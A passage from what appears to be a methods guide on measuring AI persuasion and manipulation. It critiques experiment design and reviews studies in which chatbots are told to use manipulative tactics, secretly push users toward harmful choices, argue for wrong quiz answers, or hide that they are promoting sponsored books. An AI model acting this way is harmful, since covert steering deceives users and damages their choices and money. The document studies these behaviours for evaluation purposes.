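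Persuasiveness also tended to come with inaccuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one Llama model to make things up increased its errors but did not make it more persuasive. Two models with the same effect on attitudes can leave their users very differently informed, and a trial that reports only the effect omits this important difference.

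An average can also understate how much people who initially disagree are persuaded, because it includes people who already agreed and had less room to move. In the conditions that a statistical model identified as most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, but it was 26.1 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position.

### What the comparison group should do

The choice of comparison group determines what the effect means. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of participants who supported this by 20.3 percentage points. A real campaigner's video raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots' effect is therefore 20.3 points if the question is whether they persuade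 people at all, and 6.8 points if the question is how much they add to what campaigns can already do. (Neither figure is comparable with Hackenburg's, because the share of people who support a policy is different from an average position on a scale.)

A conversation about the same issue with a chatbot that has no instructions to take sides may not be the ideal comparison, and *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK for their views on feminism, on a scale from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far). Most participants then discussed the subject aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or just to discuss the subject. They never told it to persuade anyone. A comparison group recorded their views without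 talking to an AI.

All three kinds of conversation shifted opinion. The chatbot with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to the comparison group. Had Frantzi and colleagues treated that chatbot as the zero point, they would have reached a different conclusion about the other two:

| Stance the chatbot took | Effect compared with people who recorded their views | Effect compared with the chatbot with no assigned stance |
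|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The last column is approximate because it is the difference between two published estimates. Compared with people who never spoke to the AI, participants moved much further when the chatbot argued the feminist side. Compared with people who spoke to the supposedly neutral chatbot, they moved slightly further when the persuasive chatbot argued the other side, though that difference could easily be chance.

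An evaluator can use the last column to estimate what the instruction adds to the model's ordinary behaviour, but not the chatbot's whole influence. To find out whether a product sways users without being told to, a developer needs a comparison group that either doesn't use the AI or discusses something unrelated with it.

Participants' impressions would not have revealed any of this, since they rated the chatbot about equally persuasive in all three conditions. The experiment used only one topic and one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. GPT-4o may lean towards feminism, or good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find. The size and direction of the shift will differ for other models and topics, which is a reason to measure it each time.

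### Participants who guess the purpose

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start of a trial, but the trial can still affect their answers differently. After a chatbot has spent nine minutes praising a policy, a participant who sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, while someone in the comparison group who discussed cats gets no such hint. If participants give the answer they think the researchers want, the result is a demand effect that looks exactly like persuasion.

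The best-known test is reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Also offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis sometimes made a difference, but not on average across the experiments.

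*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) credits a researcher named Sood with the objection that participants may not have taken in the hint. That would still be reassuring about the experiments Mummolo and Peterson repeated, because people who ignore an explicit hint are unlikely to act on a subtle one. It is less reassuring about AI trials, because none of the five experiments involved a conversation, and people who exchange seven messages with a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people who skim a paragraph.

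An evaluator can test for the problem directly with a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018). The method pushes participants' guesses about what the researchers expect in both directions and measures how much their answers change. In an AI trial, half of each group would read that the researchers expect people to move towards the chatbot's position, and the other half would read that the researchers expect people to resist. If the estimated effect is 7 points with the first message and 5 with the second, participants' wish to help the researchers can't explain most of it. If the estimates are 11 and 1, the trial has a serious problem.

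Across 11 standard tasks from economics, this method gave bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, which de Quidt and colleagues consider modest. But if attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, that is about 4 points, or about two-thirds of a 6-point effect. Simpler precautions also help, such as hiding the question of interest among others, as Frantzi and colleagues did by mixing their question about feminism with questions about social media and climate change.

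### The pull of a first answer

Asking for people's views at the start might make them reluctant to change their answers later, which would make the trial understate the chatbot's influence. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found that asking beforehand tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much less statistical noise. Many researchers adopted the before-and-after design as a result.

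Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with six experiments and 13,163 people, and did find that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects, by about 20% (95% interval 12% to 29%). It also reduced the standard error, typically by about 40% in the experiments that compared separate groups, as an AI trial does.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the trial. Suppose the true effect is 6 points, so that asking beforehand lowers the expected estimate to 4.8. Combining this bias of 1.2 points with the random error gives the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

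typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

| People per group | Typical error when asking before and after | Typical error when asking only after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

A larger sample reduces the random error but not the bias. Small and medium-sized trials should therefore ask about attitudes beforehand, as Jordan and colleagues recommend for most research, while a very large trial may do better without that first question. The sample size at which the two designs are equally accurate depends on the true effect and the spread of answers.

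A large trial can also ask only a random half of each group the first question, then compare the effect in the two halves to see how much asking it changes the result for that chatbot. Jordan and colleagues found that the common precaution of adding more questions between the two measurements didn't help. If anything, effects shrank slightly more with more questions in between.

### Insincere answers and dropout

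Some people who take surveys for money click through at random, and others give joke answers or have an AI write their replies. If a tenth of each group answers at random, a true effect of 6 points will look like 5.4. How common such answers are depends heavily on where the participants come from. Jordan and colleagues excluded roughly one in eight participants recruited through the survey company Lucid (681 people) for failing at least two quality checks, but only 38 of about 4,300 from its competitor Prolific.

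Removing such people before random assignment is safest. Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world and excluded anyone whose answer was incoherent, though this won't catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Excluding people after the conversation is riskier because the conversation may affect who fails the check. The experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice had this weakness because they dropped participants who could not identify the advice they had read.

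Attentive participants may still not be candid. Frantzi and colleagues point out that someone who already thought feminism had gone too far may have felt freer to say so after hearing a chatbot agree. Their answer would then change without any change in their opinion. Anonymous answers reduce this problem, and so does measuring something that demands more of the participant than moving a slider.

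Dropout can make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is when the conversation drives away people it hasn't persuaded. Suppose 50 of the 500 people in the chatbot group dislike being argued with and leave halfway through, without having changed their minds. If the average change for all 500 would have been 8 points, it is 8.9 among the 450 who remain. Subtracting the comparison group's 2-point change then gives an estimated effect of 6.9 points instead of 6.

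The remedy is to include the people who dropped out in the analysis. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. The researchers recalculated their results assuming that these people had not changed their minds. This lowered the estimate for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o only from 11.8 to 11.5 points, and the main conclusions stayed the same. With more dropout, an evaluator should also try a harsher assumption, such as that everyone who left had moved away from the chatbot's position.

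### Effects that fade

Many trials ask for people's views within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments are still fresh. To see what lasts, the researchers have to ask both groups again. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues did so after a month:

| What participants received | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
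| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |
| A 200-word message written by GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

Around 40% of the conversations' effect lasted. That is a lot for nine minutes of text chat, but anyone relying on the immediate figure would overestimate the lasting influence by more than a factor of two. The gap between formats shrank even more. The first conversation beat the short message by almost 3 points immediately afterwards, but the two were practically level a month later. The immediate results would therefore mislead someone comparing the long-term risk of a chatbot with that of an AI-written leaflet.

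These figures include only people who answered both times, and people who return after a month may differ from those who don't. But a follow-up that looks like a separate survey also makes it harder to dismiss a lasting effect as an attempt to please the researchers, because participants are less likely to connect the survey with the chatbot.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

People can change their answers about a policy without doing anything about it. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator needs to decide. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The advantage of one version over another was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour.

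An evaluator comparing the persuasiveness of two chatbots can learn a lot from measuring attitudes, and should also ask about intentions, such as how likely the participant is to vote for the policy or donate to a campaign for it. This takes almost no extra effort and doesn't require a new study design, since the comparison group can answer the same question.

O'Keefe's result concerns differences between messages, however, and can't be used to calculate how many people will act after a given change in attitude. Suppose chatbot A raises support for a charity by 6 points and chatbot B by 3. His findings suggest that A will probably also bring in more donations, but they are consistent with A persuading one extra person in ten to donate or one in a thousand. His evidence also comes from research on persuasive messages in general, so the result could hold less well for long conversations with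 an AI. To find out how many people will act, an evaluator has to give them something to do, such as signing a petition, donating or investing money.

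## Measuring what people do

Moving a slider from 50 to 58 costs a participant nothing, so an action with a cost can be stronger evidence than a stated attitude. But people also sign petitions and give to charity without any help from a chatbot. To show what an AI changed, a behavioural measure needs four things:

- The action must cost something, or participants must believe it does. The cost can be money, effort or the use of one's real name. Without one, ticking "I would donate" is just another stated attitude.
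- The evaluator must know which action the AI was pushing people towards. Choosing a sponsored book over an unsponsored one shows movement in a shopping assistant's direction, but spending longer in the shop could mean anything.
- A comparison group must have the same chance to act.
- The measure must not ask about influence. "Did the chatbot persuade you to donate?" brings back the problem of insight, and someone who hears it before deciding may keep their money to prove their independence.

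### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers often report yes-or-no actions as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an action are the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users sign a petition, compared with 20% of the comparison group:

odds with the chatbot = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

odds without it = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds ratio = 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the 95% interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

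It is tempting to read 1.71 as "71% more people signed", but the real increase is half, from 20% to 30%. The same odds ratio can also describe very different effects, depending on how common the action is:

| Share who act without the chatbot | Share who act with it, at an odds ratio of 1.71 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 50% | 63% | 13 points |

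A reader who wants to know how many people an AI moved therefore needs the percentages too.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by inventing a deadline.

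Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways. One group talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make up information. The comparison group turned over cards with short written arguments, selected to favour one side. Everyone then gave their view again and had the chance to take two actions, one of which would cost them money:

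| Domain | View | Action without payment | Action with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safer and a riskier fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

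The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or on the AI's side moved at least halfway to the AI's end of the scale. They counted it as "flipped" if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs lose information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. Brackets show odds ratios relative to the cards, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% interval excludes 1.

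| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39*) | 56% (1.46*) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83*) | 49% (2.10*) |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25*) | 40% (1.34*) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53*) | 49% (4.76*) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05*) | 65% (3.44*) |
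| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38*) | 62% (1.52*) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73*) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42*) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In finance, the AI changed both beliefs and the paid action. In public policy, it changed beliefs and petition signing but had no statistically clear effect on donations. In health, the AI that was instructed to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but hardly more people paid for a trial than with the cards. The AI that was given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

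The donation figures are too imprecise to show that the AI changed minds about policy but could not get people to donate. The odds ratio for donations was 1.25, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.58, and one of the two odds ratios for petitions was also 1.25. Donations were rarer, which makes the same odds ratio harder to detect. If the AI told to manipulate really raised the share of donors by 2.6 percentage points, an experiment of this size had slightly less than an even chance of detecting the effect. A reliable test would have needed about 2,700 people per group instead of 1,200.

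In the two AI groups combined, 14.6% of people donated, compared with 12.1% with the cards. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3.5% of the time. This is one of many comparisons a reader could make, so it isn't proof, but donations may well have risen a little.

### What the comparison with cards shows

The cards argued for one side too, so the odds ratios show only what a conversation with the AI added to one-sided reading.

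This matters most when comparing domains. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. But among people who talked to the AI told to manipulate, the share whose beliefs strengthened was highest in health (59%) and lowest in finance (49%). Comparing with the cards reverses the order because the health cards strengthened 58% of beliefs and the finance cards only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

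The raw percentages also don't show which domain is riskiest, because moving money between funds is a different task from preferring a supplement. A group that read nothing, or talked to an AI about something unrelated, would have shown how much effect the cards themselves had.

People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to take both the free and the paid actions in health and public policy, although fewer of their beliefs strengthened. But the researchers combined the AI groups with the card group for these tests. So the results show that people in India responded differently overall, which could be true even if the AI had the same effect in all three countries. To show that an AI influences people more in one country, an evaluator has to estimate its effect against the comparison group in each country and then compare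 the effects.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

The researchers also counted how often the AI used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one of these tactics, compared with 8.8% of responses from the AI given only a goal.

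Telling the AI to manipulate people made almost no difference to what they did. After talking to the AI with that instruction, 40% signed the petition and 15% donated, compared with 39% and 15% for the other version. Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that the instruction added little in these conversations. In finance and health, the same instruction led to larger changes in belief on three of the four measures, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether the tactics were the reason.

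People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Belief change was more common in conversations where the AI blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain because a language model produced them. Its labels matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of mostly harder cases.

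A reviewer who finds few manipulative statements in a model's transcripts therefore can't conclude that the model has little influence. Manipulation also isn't acceptable just because it fails. Akbulut and colleagues treat the attempt as a harm in itself, because it is aimed at bypassing the person's judgement.

### What the petition and the investment measured

Some of the study's actions are hard to interpret because the AI's goal did not determine what participants could do.

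The petition is the clearest case. Participants who ended up in favour of a policy saw a petition supporting it, and those who ended up against saw one opposing it. Suppose an AI argues for facial recognition and annoys some of its users. Here are invented results for 100 people in each group:

| Group | Signed in favour | Signed against | All signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 17 | 17 | 34 |
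| AI | 17 | 23 | 40 |

Because the petition matched each participant's final view, the AI group could sign more petitions even if every extra signature opposed what the AI wanted. Elsewhere, the study defines the measure as signing a petition that matches the AI's goal, and counting only those signatures would avoid the problem. The published totals don't show which side people signed for, so readers can't check whether the study did this. The donation measure has the same weakness, because the campaign group receiving the money also matched the participant's final view. A simpler design would give everyone the same petition, or offer both petitions and count the signatures for each side separately.

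Investing the bonus is even harder to interpret. Participants first chose a split between the two funds, the researchers locked it, and participants then decided only whether to invest the bonus in that split. Someone who completely rejected the AI's advice could still invest everything in their own plan, so the measure may show confidence in a plan more than movement towards the AI's goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking about the funds may have helped people engage with the details more than the cards did, which could make them more confident whatever they decided.

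The terms were also attractive. In the British version, £1 became £2 if the investment grew by more than 5%, became 50p if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stayed at £1. On average, investing pays whenever such growth is more than half as likely as such a loss. Anyone who worked this out had a good reason to invest, so a higher rate of investment isn't obviously a sign of harm. It would be better to let people divide the bonus between the two funds after the conversation and record how much they put into the one the AI promoted.

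Asking for an adviser is ambiguous too. People might ask because they are committed to the plan, or because they sensibly want a second opinion on what an AI has just recommended.

The stakes were also partly fictitious. The researchers invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and never invested anyone's bonus. Participants could not leave the browser window to check. Invented stakes can still work, because people who believe in them should choose as they would if the stakes were real. But anyone who realized the offers were fake had nothing to lose by saying yes, and the published survey items don't ask whether participants believed the offers. Evaluators who use invented stakes should ask participants at the end whether they believed them.

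King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has published the materials for the experiments, so other evaluators can reuse the tasks and fix these weaknesses. The company also uses such evaluations to check its models against a risk threshold for manipulation.

### Real petitions and real donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that avoid several of these problems. The researchers assigned each of their British participants one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. An AI then tried to persuade some participants to sign their petition, while a comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they completed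 the whole process, which included entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

The first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. A second experiment, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, used GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The increase was larger, at 19.7 points, but the newer models may not be the reason, since the researchers also changed some petitions and wrote new instructions for persuading people to act.

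The first experiment included more demanding actions. Participants gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation after talking to the AI. They could also raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times, but the AI added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and that effect depended on one petition about child poverty. An AI that persuades many people to sign a petition may have much less effect on actions that take more effort.

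Most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already supported the petition but had not yet signed it. Their scores on an attitude scale had little room to rise. A supporter who signs because a chatbot suggested it can truthfully say that the conversation didn't change their mind, and an evaluator who measures only attitudes would also miss this influence. In these experiments, the instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. O'Keefe's finding that attitude and behaviour results usually agree may therefore not hold for AI conversations.

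The results were similar when real money was involved. In the last of their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and some to an AI about an unrelated subject. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

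This effect looks far larger than the one on donations in Google DeepMind's experiments, but Claude's task made a large effect more likely. Claude was told to raise money for a well-known charity, and the comparison group read no arguments for giving. Gemini was told to argue about a policy, and the request for money came afterwards, from a group nobody had heard of.

About four and a half months later, participants made a new decision about donating, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on it. Fading limits the harm when persuasion changes attitudes, but it doesn't return money that people have already donated.

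### Answers that affect people's pay

A donation shows that someone acted, but not whether donating was a mistake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with right and wrong answers, so it could measure harm as well as influence.

In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some people worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for.

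| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the correct answer, and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one. These effects nearly cancel, since Claude's two accuracy figures average 68.8%, close to the 70.2% of people working alone. An evaluator who recorded only overall accuracy, without separating the questions by which way Claude argued, would have concluded that it had almost no influence.

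When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 45% of the time. People working alone got 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude accounts for about 15 of those 45 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasting questions with ones on finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

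The number of questions affects the result. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. A one-question test would have made Claude look more persuasive than the ten-question test did. Neither test necessarily predicts how people would respond to an assistant that is right nearly all the time and misleads them only once.

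Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to resist bad advice, which makes the measured harm more convincing. But the method works only for questions with a correct answer, so it can't show whether an AI is changing people's values or their views on policies that informed people disagree about.

### Choices steered by an AI with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied choices closer to the ones people bring to an assistant. The 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily large purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

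A neutral AI tried to help participants. A second AI secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of psychological tactics to use. On emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral AI, 42.3% after talking to the second, and 41.5% after talking to the third. As in the policy conversations with Gemini, giving an AI tactics as well as a hidden goal made little difference.

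The purchase results are less certain because the published figures conflict. The paper's summary puts harmful switches at 62.3% with the second AI and 35.8% with the neutral one, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The odds ratio is about 3.0 from the first pair and 4.0 from the second. The AI steered people on either version, but the figures don't support a precise estimate of the effect.

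Some of the difference in harmful switches may also come from the neutral AI steering people away from bad options, rather than from the manipulative AI doing harm. People switched to the best purchase in 31.7% of cases with the neutral AI, compared with 5.3% with the second AI. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided without an AI, so they can't separate the two effects.

The researchers decided in advance which options were harmful, so it is clear which changes in participants' choices were for the worse. But the scenarios were hypothetical, to protect participants from real losses, and someone who would buy an overpriced product in an imaginary shop might hesitate with their own money. The experiment also had only about 39 people for each combination of AI and type of problem, too few for precise estimates. Participants' ratings would not have revealed the harmful influence, since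 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the second AI found it helpful.

Developers have since released stronger models than any tested in these experiments. The quiz results in particular come from systems now several generations old.

### How many people a measure needs

Demanding actions are often rare, and rare actions require large samples. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who act in the two groups, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly

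people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 people per group, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. An evaluator who can't recruit that many can ask each person for several decisions, as in the quiz, or let people choose how much to give. If a small trial finds no effect on a rare action, that is very weak evidence that the AI is safe.

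The last column below shows how many people each group needs to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, given the share who would act without the AI. The quiz is an exception because its outcome is a score. Most of the shares are close to those in the experiments above, but the 1% in the last row is an illustration.

| Measure | What it captures | Usual weakness | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | Willingness to take a public side | Costs little, and misleads if the petition adapts to the signer's view | 400, if 34% would sign anyway |
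| Donating part of a bonus | Willingness to give up money for a cause | The sums are small, and the charity's reputation matters | 780, if 12% would donate anyway |
| Investing a bonus | Confidence in a plan | May not show whose plan it is | 390, if 52% would invest anyway |
| Paying for a product trial | Willingness to buy what the AI recommends | Few people buy, and they may doubt that the offer is real | 910, if 10% would buy anyway |
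| Asking for an adviser | Interest in taking the matter further | Can mean doubt as easily as commitment | 530, if 20% would ask anyway |
| Answering a paid quiz | Whether influence makes people more or less accurate | Works only for questions with a correct answer | 410, for a five-point change in accuracy |
| Making a hypothetical choice | Preference among options the researchers have ranked | Costs nothing, so it is close to a stated attitude | 440, if 28% would choose a harmful option anyway |
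| Taking a rare, costly step, such as joining a campaign | Serious commitment | Most trials are too small to detect a change | 8,000, if 1% would do it anyway |

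## Measuring whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Measuring how much an AI changed people's choices doesn't show whether they noticed it steering them. Noticing is worth measuring too, because people can't object to steering they haven't spotted, but it doesn't show how much they were persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot changed the views of participants who had the openly persuasive conversation, even though they were far more likely than those who chatted about autumn to think it was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations).

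Questions about awareness should come after questions about views and choices, because asking whether an assistant seems biased makes people look for bias. A sensible order runs from vague to specific:

1. "Did anything about the assistant strike you?" lets people mention bias without a prompt.
2. "Did it favour any option?" tests awareness of the attempt.
3. "Which one?" helps to separate people who noticed something real from people who guessed.
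4. "Would you have chosen differently without it?" tests awareness of the effect, which the evaluator can compare with the measured effect.

The comparison group should answer the first three questions as well, since people sometimes report things that never happened. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that 29.5% of participants who had seen no "AI-generated" label later remembered one. An evaluator can allow for such errors by subtraction:

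noticing due to the steering = reports of bias with the steering − reports of bias without it

In the eight-week experiment, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it only 0.12 points more biased, on a five-point scale, than users of the ordinary version rated theirs.

### A bookshop with a hidden sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured influence and awareness in the same online shop. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to pick one of 5,495 books to receive after the experiment. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

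Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, while the others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
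|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy was the share of the products they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, so average detection accuracy was 0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%. Most people missed the steering, but those who noticed it usually knew what the chatbot was promoting.

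The chatbot was much less persuasive when it hid its intent. It still sold about 14 percentage points more sponsored books than the neutral chatbot, compared with 34 points for the version that hid nothing. But only 14.6% of people reported bias, and detection accuracy fell by about half. A company that cares more about secrecy than sales might accept that tradeoff.

Because the books were free, Salvi and colleagues tested how much participants valued their choice by letting them keep the book or take $1 instead. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money. With the $1 offer, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions of the shop. The researchers see this as evidence of real conviction, because people who had merely given in to the chatbot should have been more likely to take the cash. The result suggests that the chatbot didn't leave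 people with books they valued less. But about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have felt strongly about their choice.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a 5-point drop means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The drop may be larger among people who had chosen a sponsored book, since the others had less reason to reconsider. Part of the drop may be a demand effect, because people who have just learned that a chatbot manipulated them can guess how they are supposed to react. However, real money depended on their answer.

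After the debriefing, people who had known from the start, through the labels, that the chatbot would promote some books changed their minds about as often as people who had no warning. They evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

### Writing suggestions that change the writer's mind

Research on biased writing aids began with a simpler experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

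The researchers asked separately about the assistant's bias and its influence, and the answers went in opposite directions:

| | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions weren't balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

People easily miss an assistant's bias when they share its opinion, because it looks balanced to them, but they may readily credit it with good ideas. People who disagree with the assistant are more likely to spot its bias but less likely to report that it influenced them. An evaluator who asked only about bias, or only about influence, would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

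The wording of both questions makes the answers harder to interpret. People rated whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", but one-sided suggestions can be reasonable. They also rated whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking, but a writer may gain a new argument without changing their opinion.

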